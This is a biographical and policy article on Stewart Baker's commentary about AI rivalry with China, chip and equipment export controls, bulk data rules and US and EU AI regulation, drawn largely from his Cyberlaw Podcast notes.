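# Stewart Baker on AI, China and national security

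## Who Stewart Baker was and why he saw technology as a contest between states

Stewart Baker (1947–2026) was an American national security lawyer. He was general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, and later a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security. From 2013 he hosted the Cyberlaw Podcast, which covered technology, security and law and ran weekly until April 2024. On the podcast, he often treated artificial intelligence as an area of rivalry between the United States and China. He and his guests discussed who should get advanced chips, how regulation would disadvantage the country that adopted it, and how intelligence agencies and hackers would use the technology. He died while jogging in late April 2026, aged 78, though accounts differ on the day.

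### Career

When Baker joined the NSA in 1992, strong encryption was spreading from governments into commercial products, and the agency stood to lose access to messages it had been able to read. It responded with the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that used "key escrow", in which custodians would hold a copy of each device's key and police with authority for a wiretap could obtain it. As Bracy recounts in *Stewart Baker, outspoken voice on cybersecurity and national security law*, Baker defended the scheme in *Wired* magazine in 1994, the year he left the agency. He argued that it gave the government no new power over citizens and only preserved the wiretaps that the law already allowed. The chip was out of use by 1996, but Baker kept arguing for government access. In Dublin in 2014, he argued that Apple and Google did more damage to Western intelligence gathering by encrypting their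 users' data than Chinese or Russian surveillance did.

In that remark, Baker judged a privacy feature by its effect on the balance between Western governments and their rivals. He also placed the blame within the United States, telling the same audience that the fight over encryption was mainly between the American government and American companies.

From 2005 to 2009 he was the first assistant secretary for policy at Homeland Security. He negotiated with European governments over airline passenger data, which Washington wanted for counterterrorism. His office also handled the department's part in the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American companies for risks to national security. According to Reason's author biography, *Stewart Baker*, he helped to drive the first rewrite of the committee's law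 and regulations in a generation. He then returned to the Washington law firm Steptoe and practised there until 2024. His work at the firm, as AFIO's obituary, *Stewart Baker*, records, included advice on CFIUS and on export controls, the rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods and technology to foreign buyers. (AFIO is the Association of Former Intelligence Officers, which he once chaired.)

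In both foreign investment review and export control, officials ask what a foreign government would gain from a deal between private parties. A lawyer who spends years on such cases has reason to see the sale of a company or a machine as a transfer of capability between states, and much of what Baker said about China reflects that view.

### The podcast as evidence

Most of the evidence for Baker's views on AI comes from the podcast and its show notes, which summarise each episode, usually in his first person. He stopped the weekly news commentary after episode 500, on 11 April 2024. Episode 501, an interview about China, came out eleven days later. Episode 502, The Cyberlaw Podcast's *The Digital Fourth Amendment with Orin Kerr* (2025), followed in May 2025 and covered the constitutional limits on police searches, not China or AI. His running commentary on AI therefore ends before most of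 the events that can now be used to test it. He stayed active in other debates. Bracy reports that early in 2026 he testified to the Senate in favour of renewing Section 702, which lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies.

The notes to The Cyberlaw Podcast (2024) mix Baker's opinions with those of his guests. In a February 2024 episode, they discussed a *New York Times* story about Chinese attempts to influence American voters through social media. One sentence in the notes includes both his guest Paul Stephan's opinion that the Russians are better at such campaigns and Baker's opinion that even the Russians are not good at them. Baker and his guests agreed that Silicon Valley's venture capitalists had thought too little about the damage their investments could do to the system that made them rich.

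Elsewhere the notes give only a guest's view, and some episodes did not include Baker, such as the one Brian Fleming hosted on 16 February 2024. The notes to two episodes in March 2024 refer to Baker as "Stewart", so someone else may have written them. Only what he says in the first person or plainly endorses can safely count as his opinion. Steptoe also published full transcripts of some 2019 episodes, including The Cyberlaw Podcast's episode 251, and these show who said what. A standing disclaimer told listeners that the speakers did not speak for their firms or clients. This mattered because Baker advised companies on some of the rules he discussed.

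### AlphaGo and the question of an arms race

In Baker's field, strategic rivalry means a long competition in which each state treats the other's technological gains as a possible loss of its own security. On that view, a company, a supply chain or a store of data can matter to defence even if the military isn't directly involved with it.

Baker's remarks from late 2017 fit the definition closely. In the notes to The Cyberlaw Podcast, he described China as gradually bringing American companies "to heel" on security issues, with some setbacks. He accused Apple, which was then resisting the FBI over locked phones, of "spineless obfuscation" after the Chinese government intercepted iCloud users' traffic. He also pointed to evidence that the Chinese government holds on to software flaws it learns of so that it can exploit them, which he thought made American agencies' use of Chinese security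 cameras "positively frightening". In the notes, "China" was also the one-word explanation for a senator's bill to widen the powers of CFIUS.

That December he discussed the military side of AI with Elsa Kania, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Analysts have compared the effect on China's leaders to the shock that the Soviet satellite Sputnik gave Americans in 1957. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation, with an industry worth one trillion yuan, or about $150 billion. The plan gave priority to "military-civil fusion", the sharing of technology between civilian industry and the armed forces.

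Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* argued that American forces had held an early edge in the technologies of information-age warfare, but that primacy in AI could remain contested between the United States and China. She worked from openly available Chinese-language documents, according to CNAS (2017), which published the study. Her title refers to an idea among some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, that combat would one day move too fast for humans to follow. An article on the PLA's response to AlphaGo in Lawfare, a national security law site where Baker was a contributing editor, extended this idea. Once fighting runs at machine speed, a human who must approve each action becomes a liability, and AI may have to take a larger part in command. Kania acknowledged that much of her research was speculative, the NZ Herald reported, because the technology and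 the policies on it were at an early stage. Her documents are better evidence of what Chinese officers expected and wanted than of what they could build.

Baker himself contributed much less. In *Did AlphaGo Launch an Arms Race With China?*, Baker (2017) wrote one sentence on the subject, saying that China's plan "seems to have been accelerated" by the "asymmetric impact" of AlphaGo across the Pacific. He presumably meant that the match had shaken Chinese planners more than American ones. He stopped short of asserting that an arms race had begun, and raised the possibility only in his headlines, as a question. His headline for The Volokh Conspiracy, a libertarian-leaning law blog, named Google instead of AlphaGo, asking *Did Google just start an arms race with China?* The choice of Google is revealing because the company had only demonstrated a program that played a board game, yet a rival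 government drew military conclusions from it regardless of what the company intended.

He was more direct in March 2019, when Kania returned with Sam Bendett to discuss what China and Russia had learned from the American way of fighting and from Russia's campaign in Syria. Baker summed up his guests' answer as "everything". In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Imitation is the sincerest form of flattery*, he argued that Americans should take no comfort from being copied and should worry about complacency and the unpleasant military surprises that would follow it. This is his plainest first-person statement of the danger in these interviews, and it concerns military technology in general. He applied the same worry to AI that July, when his guests were Paul Scharre of CNAS and Greg Allen of the Defense Department's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He asked them whether the United States was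 at risk of losing the AI race with China. According to CNAS (2019), they told him that hope remained and explained how the country could keep its lead. In March 2020 Kania returned to compare the strengths and weaknesses of AI development in the two countries, as Baker (2020) noted in *The (Almost) COVID-19-Free Episode*.

### A second Cold War

By 2024 Baker was calling China, Russia and their allies "our rivals in the new Cold War". He used the phrase in the 7 March notes to The Cyberlaw Podcast, in an episode about the bulk data rule, which restricts the sale of Americans' sensitive data to such countries.

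Six weeks later Baker came out of his brief retirement to interview Dmitri Alperovitch about his book *World on the Brink*. Alperovitch emigrated from the Soviet Union as a child, co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, and investigated the Chinese break-in at Google in 2010, which he named Operation Aurora. According to the National Security Institute's summary, *Live Podcast Recording with Author Dmitri Alperovitch*, he argues that the United States is already in "Cold War II" with China and that Taiwan is where it could become a war between nuclear powers.

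Baker set out the argument of Alperovitch's book in *World on the Brink*, in The Volokh Conspiracy. The book opens with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, a scenario Alperovitch based on conversations with Taiwanese leaders and military experts and on his own study of the terrain. The rest of the book is about preventing it. He argues that the United States needs a strategy of deterrence that, as in the first Cold War, draws on economic, diplomatic, technological and military strength. He also thinks China has deep weaknesses, including a coming population collapse and the middle-income trap, the slowdown that keeps many growing economies from becoming rich. Even so, he expects Washington to face hard choices because it has obligations in the rest of the world.

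These are Alperovitch's claims. Baker responded briefly that he had read the book and liked it, and he called the invasion scenario "chillingly realistic". He ended by observing that two immigrants, Henry Kissinger and Zbigniew Brzezinski, had played a remarkable part in the first Cold War as national security advisers, and he asked whether it was too late to nominate Alperovitch for the same role in the second.

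With that compliment, Baker endorsed the author and his general picture, but did not commit himself to the forecast about China's population or to any particular view of when an invasion might come. He had already adopted the Cold War frame, having used the phrase in March, and his version was broader than his guest's because it included Russia. The notes to the interview do not mention AI, but the two men discussed working with Japan and the Netherlands to slow China's progress in semiconductors, the chips on which AI systems run.

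### How he argued

Baker enjoyed opposition. In his 2017 Volokh Conspiracy post, he warned libertarian readers that he was openly sceptical of much of what they believed, especially when it meant giving up counterterrorism tools for privacy. After his death, nine of his fellow contributing editors at Lawfare described his way of arguing in *Remembering Lawfare Contributing Editor Stewart Baker* (Antón, Chesney and colleagues, 2026).

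The most exact account of how Baker argued is a tribute by an adversary, Herb Lin, and it is also a warning to anyone who reads Baker's work. Lin directed the 1996 National Academies study of American encryption policy, which Baker opposed. Lin recalled that Baker's arguments led to conclusions he thought wrong, yet he could find no flaw in the steps. Lin saw only later that Baker had "set the terms of engagement itself" and had framed the question so that Baker's answer was nearly inevitable. Lin could win only by rejecting those terms, but by the time he realised this, Baker had already taken him through the reasoning.

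Paul Rosenzweig, who had also worked on policy at Homeland Security, thought that when Baker provoked people, it was nearly always to expose a hidden assumption. Baker might ask, for example, why the government should forbid companies to hack back at intruders when it cannot protect them itself. Annie Antón and Peter Swire described a cartoon that Baker brought to a privacy conference a month before he died. It was about the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which had promised to safeguard location data for "all sensitive locations". The same data could identify American troops on secret bases. In the cartoon someone asks whether the commission will treat military bases as sensitive, and the answer is no. Baker used the cartoon to show that a rule meant to protect privacy failed to address defence.

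In 2019 Baker asked Scharre and Allen whether the United States was losing the AI race with China, and the question works as Lin described. Answering it means accepting that there is a single race between two countries and that the United States has a lead to lose. People who accept this then judge every policy only by which country it slows down. A listener who dislikes the result has to dispute the question itself.

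Some people have questioned the idea of a race, including Kania, Baker's own guest. She later joined Helen Toner, a fellow researcher at Georgetown University, for the Future of Life Institute's *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*. The institute called the arms race a "trope" in its introduction. Kania and Toner discussed China's technical difficulties and the collaboration between Chinese and American technologists, which the picture of a race tends to hide. In June 2026, after Baker's death, Ryan Hass took up the same doubt with Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*. The think tank's summary puts the United States ahead in software and in large models that carry out tasks on their own, and China ahead in physical AI. If that is right, neither country leads in every part of AI. Kania's evidence that Chinese officers were planning for a contest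 in AI still holds, because it comes from their own documents and doesn't depend on calling the contest a race.

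## Keeping chips, chip-making tools and data from China

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued rules to keep China from buying or making the chips that train and run the most capable AI systems. Baker discussed these export controls in more than a dozen episodes between then and April 2024. He usually took the aim for granted and questioned whether the government could achieve it.

### How a chip control works

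Chip export controls set a performance limit, and a seller needs a government licence to send China any chip above it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls*, the American limit is roughly the level of the H100, an AI processor from the American company Nvidia. The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it both calculated fast and exchanged data fast with other chips, so Nvidia could keep selling China the H800, in effect an H100 with slower connections. The Commerce Department closed that gap in October 2023, and the foundation counts the controls as fully in force only from then.

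A limit on chips would soon stop working if China could buy the machines that make them. The October 2022 rules therefore also controlled manufacturing equipment, which Miller & Chevalier's *New Export Controls Related to China and Big Changes to the EAR* lists separately from the controls on chips and supercomputers. The rules also covered software, people, the transfer of know-how and American components inside foreign products, according to Asia Times' *US chipping away at semiconductor supply chains*.

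Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, so the US government controls their sale through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Patja, Priess and Rasser (2022), in *The US, China, and Semiconductors*, discussed how the rule can stop companies anywhere from selling certain advanced chips to Chinese buyers without an American licence. Equipment is harder to control this way. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and Japanese firms make other essential tools. A full equipment embargo therefore requires the Dutch and Japanese governments to pass their own rules.

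Baker never set out the whole case for the controls in one place. It rests on four claims: that advanced AI needs advanced chips, that China cannot soon make them, that allies will keep supporting the controls, and that delaying China is worth the lost sales and the retaliation. Most of the evidence on these claims dates from 2025 and 2026 and was not written in response to Baker. He has no known comments on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek or on the chip sales that Washington approved in 2025.

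### Whether AI needs the best chips

Baker offered no argument for this claim. He came closest in May 2023, when he and Maury Shenk, a regular guest, discussed developers who used published models and data sets to avoid the huge cost of training new models. In the notes to The Cyberlaw Podcast, he called this a "surprisingly successful fast-follower strategy" and wondered whether the free material would stay available as competition grew. He was thinking of Europe, which had few AI companies. But a Chinese laboratory could use the same strategy, and would then need fewer of the chips that Washington was withholding.

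In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 for only $5.6 million. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) described one way scarcity had made DeepSeek more efficient. The H800 exchanges data slowly, so the company's engineers programmed it at a lower level than Nvidia's standard software and set aside some of each chip's processing units to manage traffic between chips. The method worked, but it took up 20 of the 132 units on each chip, or about 15 per cent.

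RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) drew the opposite conclusion from the same model. According to the paper, DeepSeek exploited gaps in the controls: legal sales of chips that matched American performance, smuggling, weak oversight of manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC, and rule changes so slow that Chinese buyers could stockpile. If so, DeepSeek had good chips, and its success is poor evidence of what a company can do without them.

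DeepSeek's own statements support RAND's reading. Matt Pottinger and Ben Buchanan reported in The New York Times' *Trump Is Helping China Realize Its Dream of A.I. Dominance* that the company's chief executive had named access to chips as its biggest obstacle in 2024. When DeepSeek released a new model late in 2025, it conceded that the model trailed American ones and gave limited computing power as the main reason. Buchanan had advised the Biden White House on AI and was defending its policy, but DeepSeek was famous for doing more with less and had little to gain from the admission. The evidence supports a weaker claim than the controls are often said to need. A laboratory can build a good model on second-rate or scarce chips, but a country short of chips can build and run fewer models. The Foundation for American Innovation makes the same distinction, describing the target as China's total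 computing power for AI, more than any single project.

### Whether China can make its own

Baker took Chinese chip-making seriously before the controls began. In July 2022 he reported that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had been producing 7-nanometre chips for months without announcing it. Chip generations are named in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean more transistors in the same space. Intel and GlobalFoundries, the main American producers, were not yet making 7-nanometre chips commercially. Baker thought the implications for national security "plain": if Chinese products became cheap enough to dominate the market, even security agencies would have to buy them. He was worried here about American dependence on Chinese chips, and did not mention AI.

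By January 2023 Baker was more hopeful, thinking that the United States was doing better than expected and that China might be easing off after spending billions on high-end chips. His guest Dmitri Alperovitch was less sure. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, had survived American sanctions, and Alperovitch thought China could dominate slightly less advanced chips, which make up much of the market.

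In late August 2023 Huawei released a phone with impressive specifications, and in September some observers declared that the controls were failing. The Commerce Department replied that it had no evidence China could make advanced chips "at scale". Baker commented, "But the Commerce Department would say that, wouldn't they?" In October the department tightened nearly every part of the rules. Baker suggested that such severe changes made the original version look like a failure.

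He was right about the original rules. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later blamed failures in the earlier controls for part of DeepSeek's success. On production at scale, however, the department's answer has held up better than his joke. ICLE cites an estimate that the controls kept SMIC's 7-nanometre output to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, when the company had planned hundreds of thousands. (A wafer is the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts many chips.)

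The quality of China's chips has also lagged. An analyst interviewed for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* judged that Huawei had probably stalled at 7 nanometres, the generation SMIC had reached by 2022. Huawei's best chip at the time of the interview, the Ascend 910C, joined two older processors in one package and had slightly worse specifications than an H100. Pottinger and Buchanan, who both advocate the controls, projected that China would produce only 1 to 3 per cent as much computing power as American companies. Even if that forecast is much too low, China would still be far behind in volume.

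This gap is not permanent. In May 2023 Baker and Jeffery Atik agreed that Nvidia had much to fear from a Chinese effort to build a national champion in AI chips. A ban on Nvidia's products gives any such champion a protected home market. CSIS therefore said the success of the controls depends on stopping large-scale smuggling and preventing Huawei and SMIC from offering a workable alternative to American chips.

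### Whether the allies will hold the line

Baker first assessed the October 2022 rules five days after their announcement. He and Brian Fleming agreed that the rules would be a big deal for all American technology companies, and "probably a disaster for them in the long run" if allies did not join. The next week's episode, Lawfare's *Chip Wars*, opened with David Kris describing the massive disruption to China's chip industry and its Western suppliers, but reached no conclusion about the final consequences.

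Fairness between allies had come up that July, when Washington was pressing the Dutch to stop ASML's sales to China. Alperovitch urged better use of export controls, but he and Dave Aitel, another guest, warned that the United States had to put the same burdens on its own firms as on its allies' firms. If the Dutch government gives up ASML's Chinese orders, it will not want an American competitor to fill them.

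At the end of January 2023 the Biden administration reached a deal with Japan and the Netherlands. The notes to that episode describe some kind of deal as "essential" for the United States, but add that the details were critical for the other two countries and would require flexibility from the Commerce Department. Nathan Simington assessed the deal, so this may be his view as much as Baker's. By April, Alperovitch reported that Japan had tightened its equipment rules in line with the American and Dutch ones, so Baker's condition for a disaster had not been met.

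In an October 2023 episode, Baker and Atik puzzled over the Commerce Department's decision to let South Korean memory-chip makers keep using American technology in their Chinese plants. In December, Paul Stephan saw the American decision not to trust Saudi Arabia as a partner in restricting China's AI ambitions as a sign that countries were trading less freely and that a "new mercantilism" was rising. The notes to The Cyberlaw Podcast (2023) record no separate opinion from Baker on the Saudis.

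In November 2023 Baker and Jordan Schneider discussed reports of a criminal investigation into Applied Materials, a large American maker of chip-making equipment, over shipments to SMIC. Baker gave no opinion on the company's conduct. The case mattered to the alliance because, as Alperovitch and Aitel had warned, Washington could hardly ask ASML to give up Chinese business if it let American toolmakers supply SMIC.

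In 2025 the strain on the coalition came from Washington. The Trump administration allowed Nvidia and its American rival AMD to sell a range of advanced AI chips to China in return for giving the US government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. Speakers on a Lawfare podcast that August discussed the harm this might do to the countries that had joined in restricting China's access. They also questioned whether the deal was legal, because it appeared to be an export tax, which the Constitution forbids.

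### Whether the delay is worth the cost

Baker had more to say about Chinese retaliation than about any other drawback of the restrictions, and he thought it feeble. In November 2022 he was most intrigued by a discussion of China's "remarkably limited options" for striking back. When a Chinese ambassador threatened the Dutch in March 2023, Baker paraphrased the threat as a promise to punish them once China had worked out how. He added that it was nice to compete with a country that was demonstrably worse than the United States at handling companies and other governments. China then barred critical infrastructure operators from buying memory chips from the American firm Micron, and Baker called this a surprisingly weak response. The December 2023 notes describe China's restrictions on graphite exports as "weirdly self-defeating", since China was in effect announcing that it would be an unreliable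 supplier.

These judgements have held up less well than his others. The notes from January 2023 had already named rare earths, metals essential to motors and electronics, as a market China dominated and would use to hobble American companies. China tightened its controls on them in 2025, which gave it far more leverage than graphite or Micron had.

Baker was more worried about lost sales. In May 2023 he wrote that the chip wars might in the long run be the disaster that Nvidia's chief executive foresaw. He never weighed that loss against the value of the delay, estimated how long the controls would delay China, or said what the United States should do with the extra time. Buchanan addressed the last point in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025. He argued that a lead in computing power gives the country time but doesn't make it safe, and that the advantage disappears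 unless the country also builds energy supply, enforces its rules and uses AI well inside the government.

In December 2025 the Trump administration relaxed the controls on Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, and the Commerce Department began approving licences case by case, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*. Some analysts feared that Nvidia would fill Chinese orders with factory capacity that could have served American customers. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing called the change a very significant reversal, because the Biden administration had tried to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips and AI. Pottinger and Buchanan opposed the sales, according to the Hoover Institution's *Hoover Daily Report* (2025). In April 2026 Alperovitch urged a House committee to maintain export controls and close the loopholes. He testified that selling China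 the best AI chips was like selling the Soviets rockets during the race to the moon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026).

Baker's record does not show which side he would have taken. He had feared for Nvidia's future, a reason to favor selling, but he had also mocked the first controls as too weak to work.

### Chip factories and investment

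The United States also tried to make more chips at home. The CHIPS Act, signed in August 2022, provided $52.7 billion for the domestic industry, according to Steinfeld (2025). While Congress was debating the subsidies, Baker thought they were more likely to pass than he had expected. His guest Michael Ellis described them as unapologetic industrial policy and a throwback to the 1980s, when the federal government organised a consortium to support American chipmakers.

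Baker's doubts were about how the US subsidies would be administered. After Schneider described a corruption scandal in China's subsidy programme, Baker wondered when the United States would have a similar scandal, according to the notes to Lawfare's *All the Cyberlaw You Missed in August*. He later reported delays. In September 2023 Atik told him that TSMC was finding Japan a more competitive place to build than the United States. In January 2024 Baker and Sultan Meghji discussed how slowly the money was reaching chipmakers and the political pressure to finish the deals before the November election. Baker wrote that even handing out big checks "turns out to be harder than it first sounds."

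He was similarly sceptical about rules on American investment in China. In June 2022 his guest Matthew Heiman explained a bill that would have officials review American investments in rival countries, much as CFIUS reviews foreign purchases in the United States. The aim was to slow the flow of expertise and capital to China. Baker predicted that the bill would pass, if at all, as part of a larger one that Congress had to enact. The Biden administration acted by executive order in August 2023, and the Treasury began with an "advance notice of proposed rulemaking", a request for comments before it drafts a rule. After so many delays, Baker suggested changing "advance" to "ambivalent".

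By February 2024, a House committee had published a report alleging a link between American venture capital firms and human rights abuses in China. Baker and Paul Rosenzweig agreed that the investors' neglect of the wider consequences was "not likely to last much longer".

### Personal data

Baker supported limits on data exports before the government proposed any. In December 2022 he thought a call for such controls from the US Naval Institute, a military association, made sense. Two months later he complained that a Duke University study of data brokers did not clearly distinguish sales of records about individuals from sales of totals for groups. His guest Nick Weaver answered that a buyer can often identify individuals in grouped data.

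The bulk data rule grew out of CFIUS, where Baker had once worked. Adam Hickey, whose former office was drafting the rule, explained on the podcast in March 2024 that the committee had spent years trying to impose data controls one company at a time. An executive order now allowed the Justice Department to write general rules. Baker expected "years of slow-motion regulation".

A week later he interviewed Lee Licata, the Justice Department official responsible for national security data risk. In his introduction in The Volokh Conspiracy, Baker criticised a senator's "weird" plan to stop American agencies from buying data that China and Russia could still buy. Licata explained how the rule works in ChinaTalk's *DOJ vs Data Espionage*. It prohibits or restricts certain deals between an American and a "country of concern", or a person whom such a country owns, controls or has jurisdiction over.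 It applies when the deal would give that country access to bulk sensitive personal data or government-related data. On a Lawfare podcast, Devin DeBacker of the Justice Department compared the rule to sanctions or export controls.

The Justice Department moved faster than Baker had feared. It released the final rule in the last days of the Biden administration, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Securing Americans' Sensitive Data* (2025). The rule took effect on 8 April 2025 and covers China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, according to Ethisphere's *What the DOJ's Bulk Data Rule Means for You* (2025).

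In his notes on the rule, Baker treated the data as a security risk and did not discuss its use in training AI. The comparison with export controls is also limited, because a buyer can copy data any number of times, while a smuggled chip adds only one chip to China's supply and the embargo still restricts the rest. And the rule cannot recover data that American brokers sold before it took effect.

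## Whether regulation would cost the United States its lead

Baker usually didn't question the aim of export controls, though they cost American companies sales. He was much harder on domestic rules on how companies may build and use AI, and attacked almost every one that came up on the podcast. His attacks can sound like a single argument about China, which depends on three separate claims: that the rules are badly made, that they slow American companies, and that the delay helps China. A person can believe one of these without the others, because a clumsy law may leave research untouched, and a law that does slow American companies may help China little if Chinese companies are far behind.

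### What Baker said about China

In the show notes from 2023 and 2024, Baker complained again and again that AI rules were badly made. He argued less often that they slowed companies. In May 2023, according to the notes to The Cyberlaw Podcast, he mocked Senator Richard Blumenthal for panicking that Europe was ahead in "industry-killing regulation". In July he observed that the American and European economies had each been worth about $15 trillion fifteen years earlier. The American economy had since grown to nearly $25 trillion while Europe's had barely moved, and he found it hard to believe that EU technology policy had not contributed. (Part of that gap reflects the euro's fall against the dollar.)

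He also thought companies would move to escape rules. In June 2023 he praised Japan, an American ally, for deciding that AI developers would owe nothing for training models on copyrighted works, and predicted that companies would flock there.

In the notes, Baker never plainly says that regulating AI would help China. He came closest on 28 June 2023, when he suggested that people who complained that the EU or China was getting ahead of the United States in AI regulation, including Senator Mark Warner, didn't "quite understand the race we're running". He presumably meant that the race was to build AI, and that nobody wins it by regulating first. He did not estimate how long American rules would delay the United States or explain what China would do with that time. That March he had hoped that Google's fear of politically incorrect AI would spread to Chinese companies, which assumes that caution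 holds a company back.

Baker came closer to the full argument in March 2023, when he and Mark MacCarthy discussed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into cloud computing. The notes to The Cyberlaw Podcast criticize the commission for neglecting how weakening American cloud providers would affect national security, when the alternatives were largely Chinese. Baker never applied that reasoning to an AI law in the notes, though he had good occasions to do so.

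At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that heavy-handed rules could slow American industry while China moved faster. Such fears were common that year, and Helen Toner and two co-authors addressed them in a *Foreign Affairs* article that *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes. In his notes on the hearing, Baker teases Altman for embracing regulation but leaves out the warning about China. An open letter that spring called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Baker found it "hardly persuasive", objecting that "safety" had come to mean policing language.

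He also knew that China was regulating AI. In April 2023 he joked that Beijing must have asked ChatGPT to collect every regulatory proposal ever made and translate them into Chinese law. By September, according to the notes, China had watered down its rules and moved towards the voluntary American and British approach, "for now".

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The draft sorted systems mainly by use and imposed heavy duties on uses such as hiring. A chatbot has no single use, so the drafters had to add separate rules for general-purpose models during negotiations over the law. Baker mainly criticized these additions. In May 2023 he called the original plan coherent, if aggressive, and wrote that it had "collapsed into a welter of half-thought-out improvisations". Dozens of European executives made much the same complaint in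 an open letter that summer.

In November France and Germany demanded an overhaul of the EU's AI law, and members of the European Parliament walked out of the talks. Baker titled that week's episode of The Cyberlaw Podcast "The Brussels Defect: Too Early is Worse Than Too Late", a play on "the Brussels effect", the tendency of companies everywhere to adopt EU rules. Two weeks later he proposed renaming the law the OBE Act, for "overtaken by events". In the podcast's January 2024 notes, he wrote that Europe had "rushed to market" with the law to beat other regulators and predicted disastrous unintended consequences.

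His second charge was protectionism. Europe had almost no AI companies of its own, which in his view made strict rules easier to pass. In October 2023 he suggested that officials were already shaping the law's scope to cover popular models that weren't especially risky, because those models would bring in fees. The French and German revolt complicates the charge, since the draft also threatened a French and a German company. According to the notes, the drafters hit those two by accident in their enthusiasm for hurting American companies.

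In February 2024 Baker predicted that Europe would not repeat the worldwide success of its privacy law, the GDPR. He wrote that the European market was "now small enough for AI companies to ignore" if regulators became arbitrary. In May 2023 he and Maury Shenk had described a milder outcome, in which companies would build for the rest of the world and add European restrictions afterwards. In either case the EU's AI Act would do little to slow American research, which weakens the case that European regulation endangered the American lead.

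The Act became law in August 2024. Its first bans applied from February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models from August 2025. American developers did not ignore Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models, though Meta refused. Baker's complaint about timing has held up better. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for many systems and 2028 for others, partly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

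### State and city rules

In late 2023 California's privacy agency published draft rules on automated decisions. Baker and his guest Jane Bambauer thought the draft appeared to require a public notice whenever a company used a spreadsheet of personal data to make a business decision. Baker considered it the most "toxic" source of unexpected lawsuits and penalties for technology companies since Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act. The Illinois law lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent. It sets damages for each violation, so class actions have cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars.

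California completed its rules in September 2025, and companies have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. The final version covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It exempts spreadsheets that do not replace human judgement, so the agency in effect conceded Baker's point about breadth. His comparison with Illinois was weaker, because state officials enforce the California rules and individuals cannot sue under them.

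In July 2023 Baker predicted that governments would try to stall AI and cited New York City's law on automated hiring, which he said made employers disclose all the evidence needed to sue them for discrimination. By January 2024, MacCarthy reported, employers seemed to have persuaded themselves that they weren't making automated decisions and had nothing to disclose. The law may well have been badly designed, but a rule that employers can avoid so easily does not slow them much.

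### President Biden's order

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Baker had doubted it would have much effect, because he expected it to focus on government purchasing. The Cyberlaw Podcast's notes from the day after the signing say that it "may or may not actually have real impact on the field". The notes from a week later, after Jim Dempsey had gone through the text, describe it as "surprisingly regulatory".

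Biden's order relied mainly on the Defense Production Act for enforcement, a Korean War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Biden used it to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety tests to the government. In January 2024 Baker and Sultan Meghji discussed a Republican plan to attack the order by arguing that the Act "simply doesn't authorize what the order calls for". Baker called the plan "very plausible", according to The Cyberlaw Podcast's notes, which contain no legal analysis by him.

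No court settled the question, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The objection, whether or not it was right, concerned the president's legal authority. The order required companies to report on their models, but not to get permission before building them.

### Catastrophic risk and the Gladstone report

Baker opposed these rules even though he thought AI could be dangerous. In April 2023 he had "no doubt that a potential existential issue lurks" beneath the most ambitious AI projects. The next month Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and warned of the danger to humanity. MacCarthy called such risks a fantasy. Baker replied that they concerned him more than the problems other regulators wanted to tackle, especially bias, where he thought regulation was a disguised way to impose quotas. In June he was "utterly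 flummoxed" that people on the left thought existential threats were not worth discussing until regulators had dealt with more immediate harms.

Baker also disagreed with opponents of regulation. He found the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's essay against AI regulation persuasive until Andreessen suggested using AI to stop people who use AI for harm. Baker answered that this doesn't work, just as adding more encryption doesn't stop the crimes that encryption makes possible.

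His doubts were strongest in October 2023, when Hinton and other prominent researchers urged AI companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety and accept liability for serious harm. Baker and Scott Shapiro wondered how dangerous AI could be when the best systems got multiplication right only 85 per cent of the time. Multiplication was a poor test, because a model can use a calculator and writing malicious code does not depend on long multiplication. In February 2024 Baker warned listeners that they were hearing lawyers "holding forth on the frontiers of technology" as he and Paul Rosenzweig speculated that models trained on many tasks would learn to generalise and so get better at learning new ones.

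That April, in one of the last regular episodes of The Cyberlaw Podcast, he said he was surprised by how many people saw no reason to worry about catastrophic risk. He thought some of them wanted to have a clever opinion and many were ideological, afraid that talk of the end of the world would distract from causes such as face recognition. To counter such views, he recommended the Gladstone report, which David Kris summarised on the show. He found its account of the danger "more persuasive than its prescriptions for regulation".

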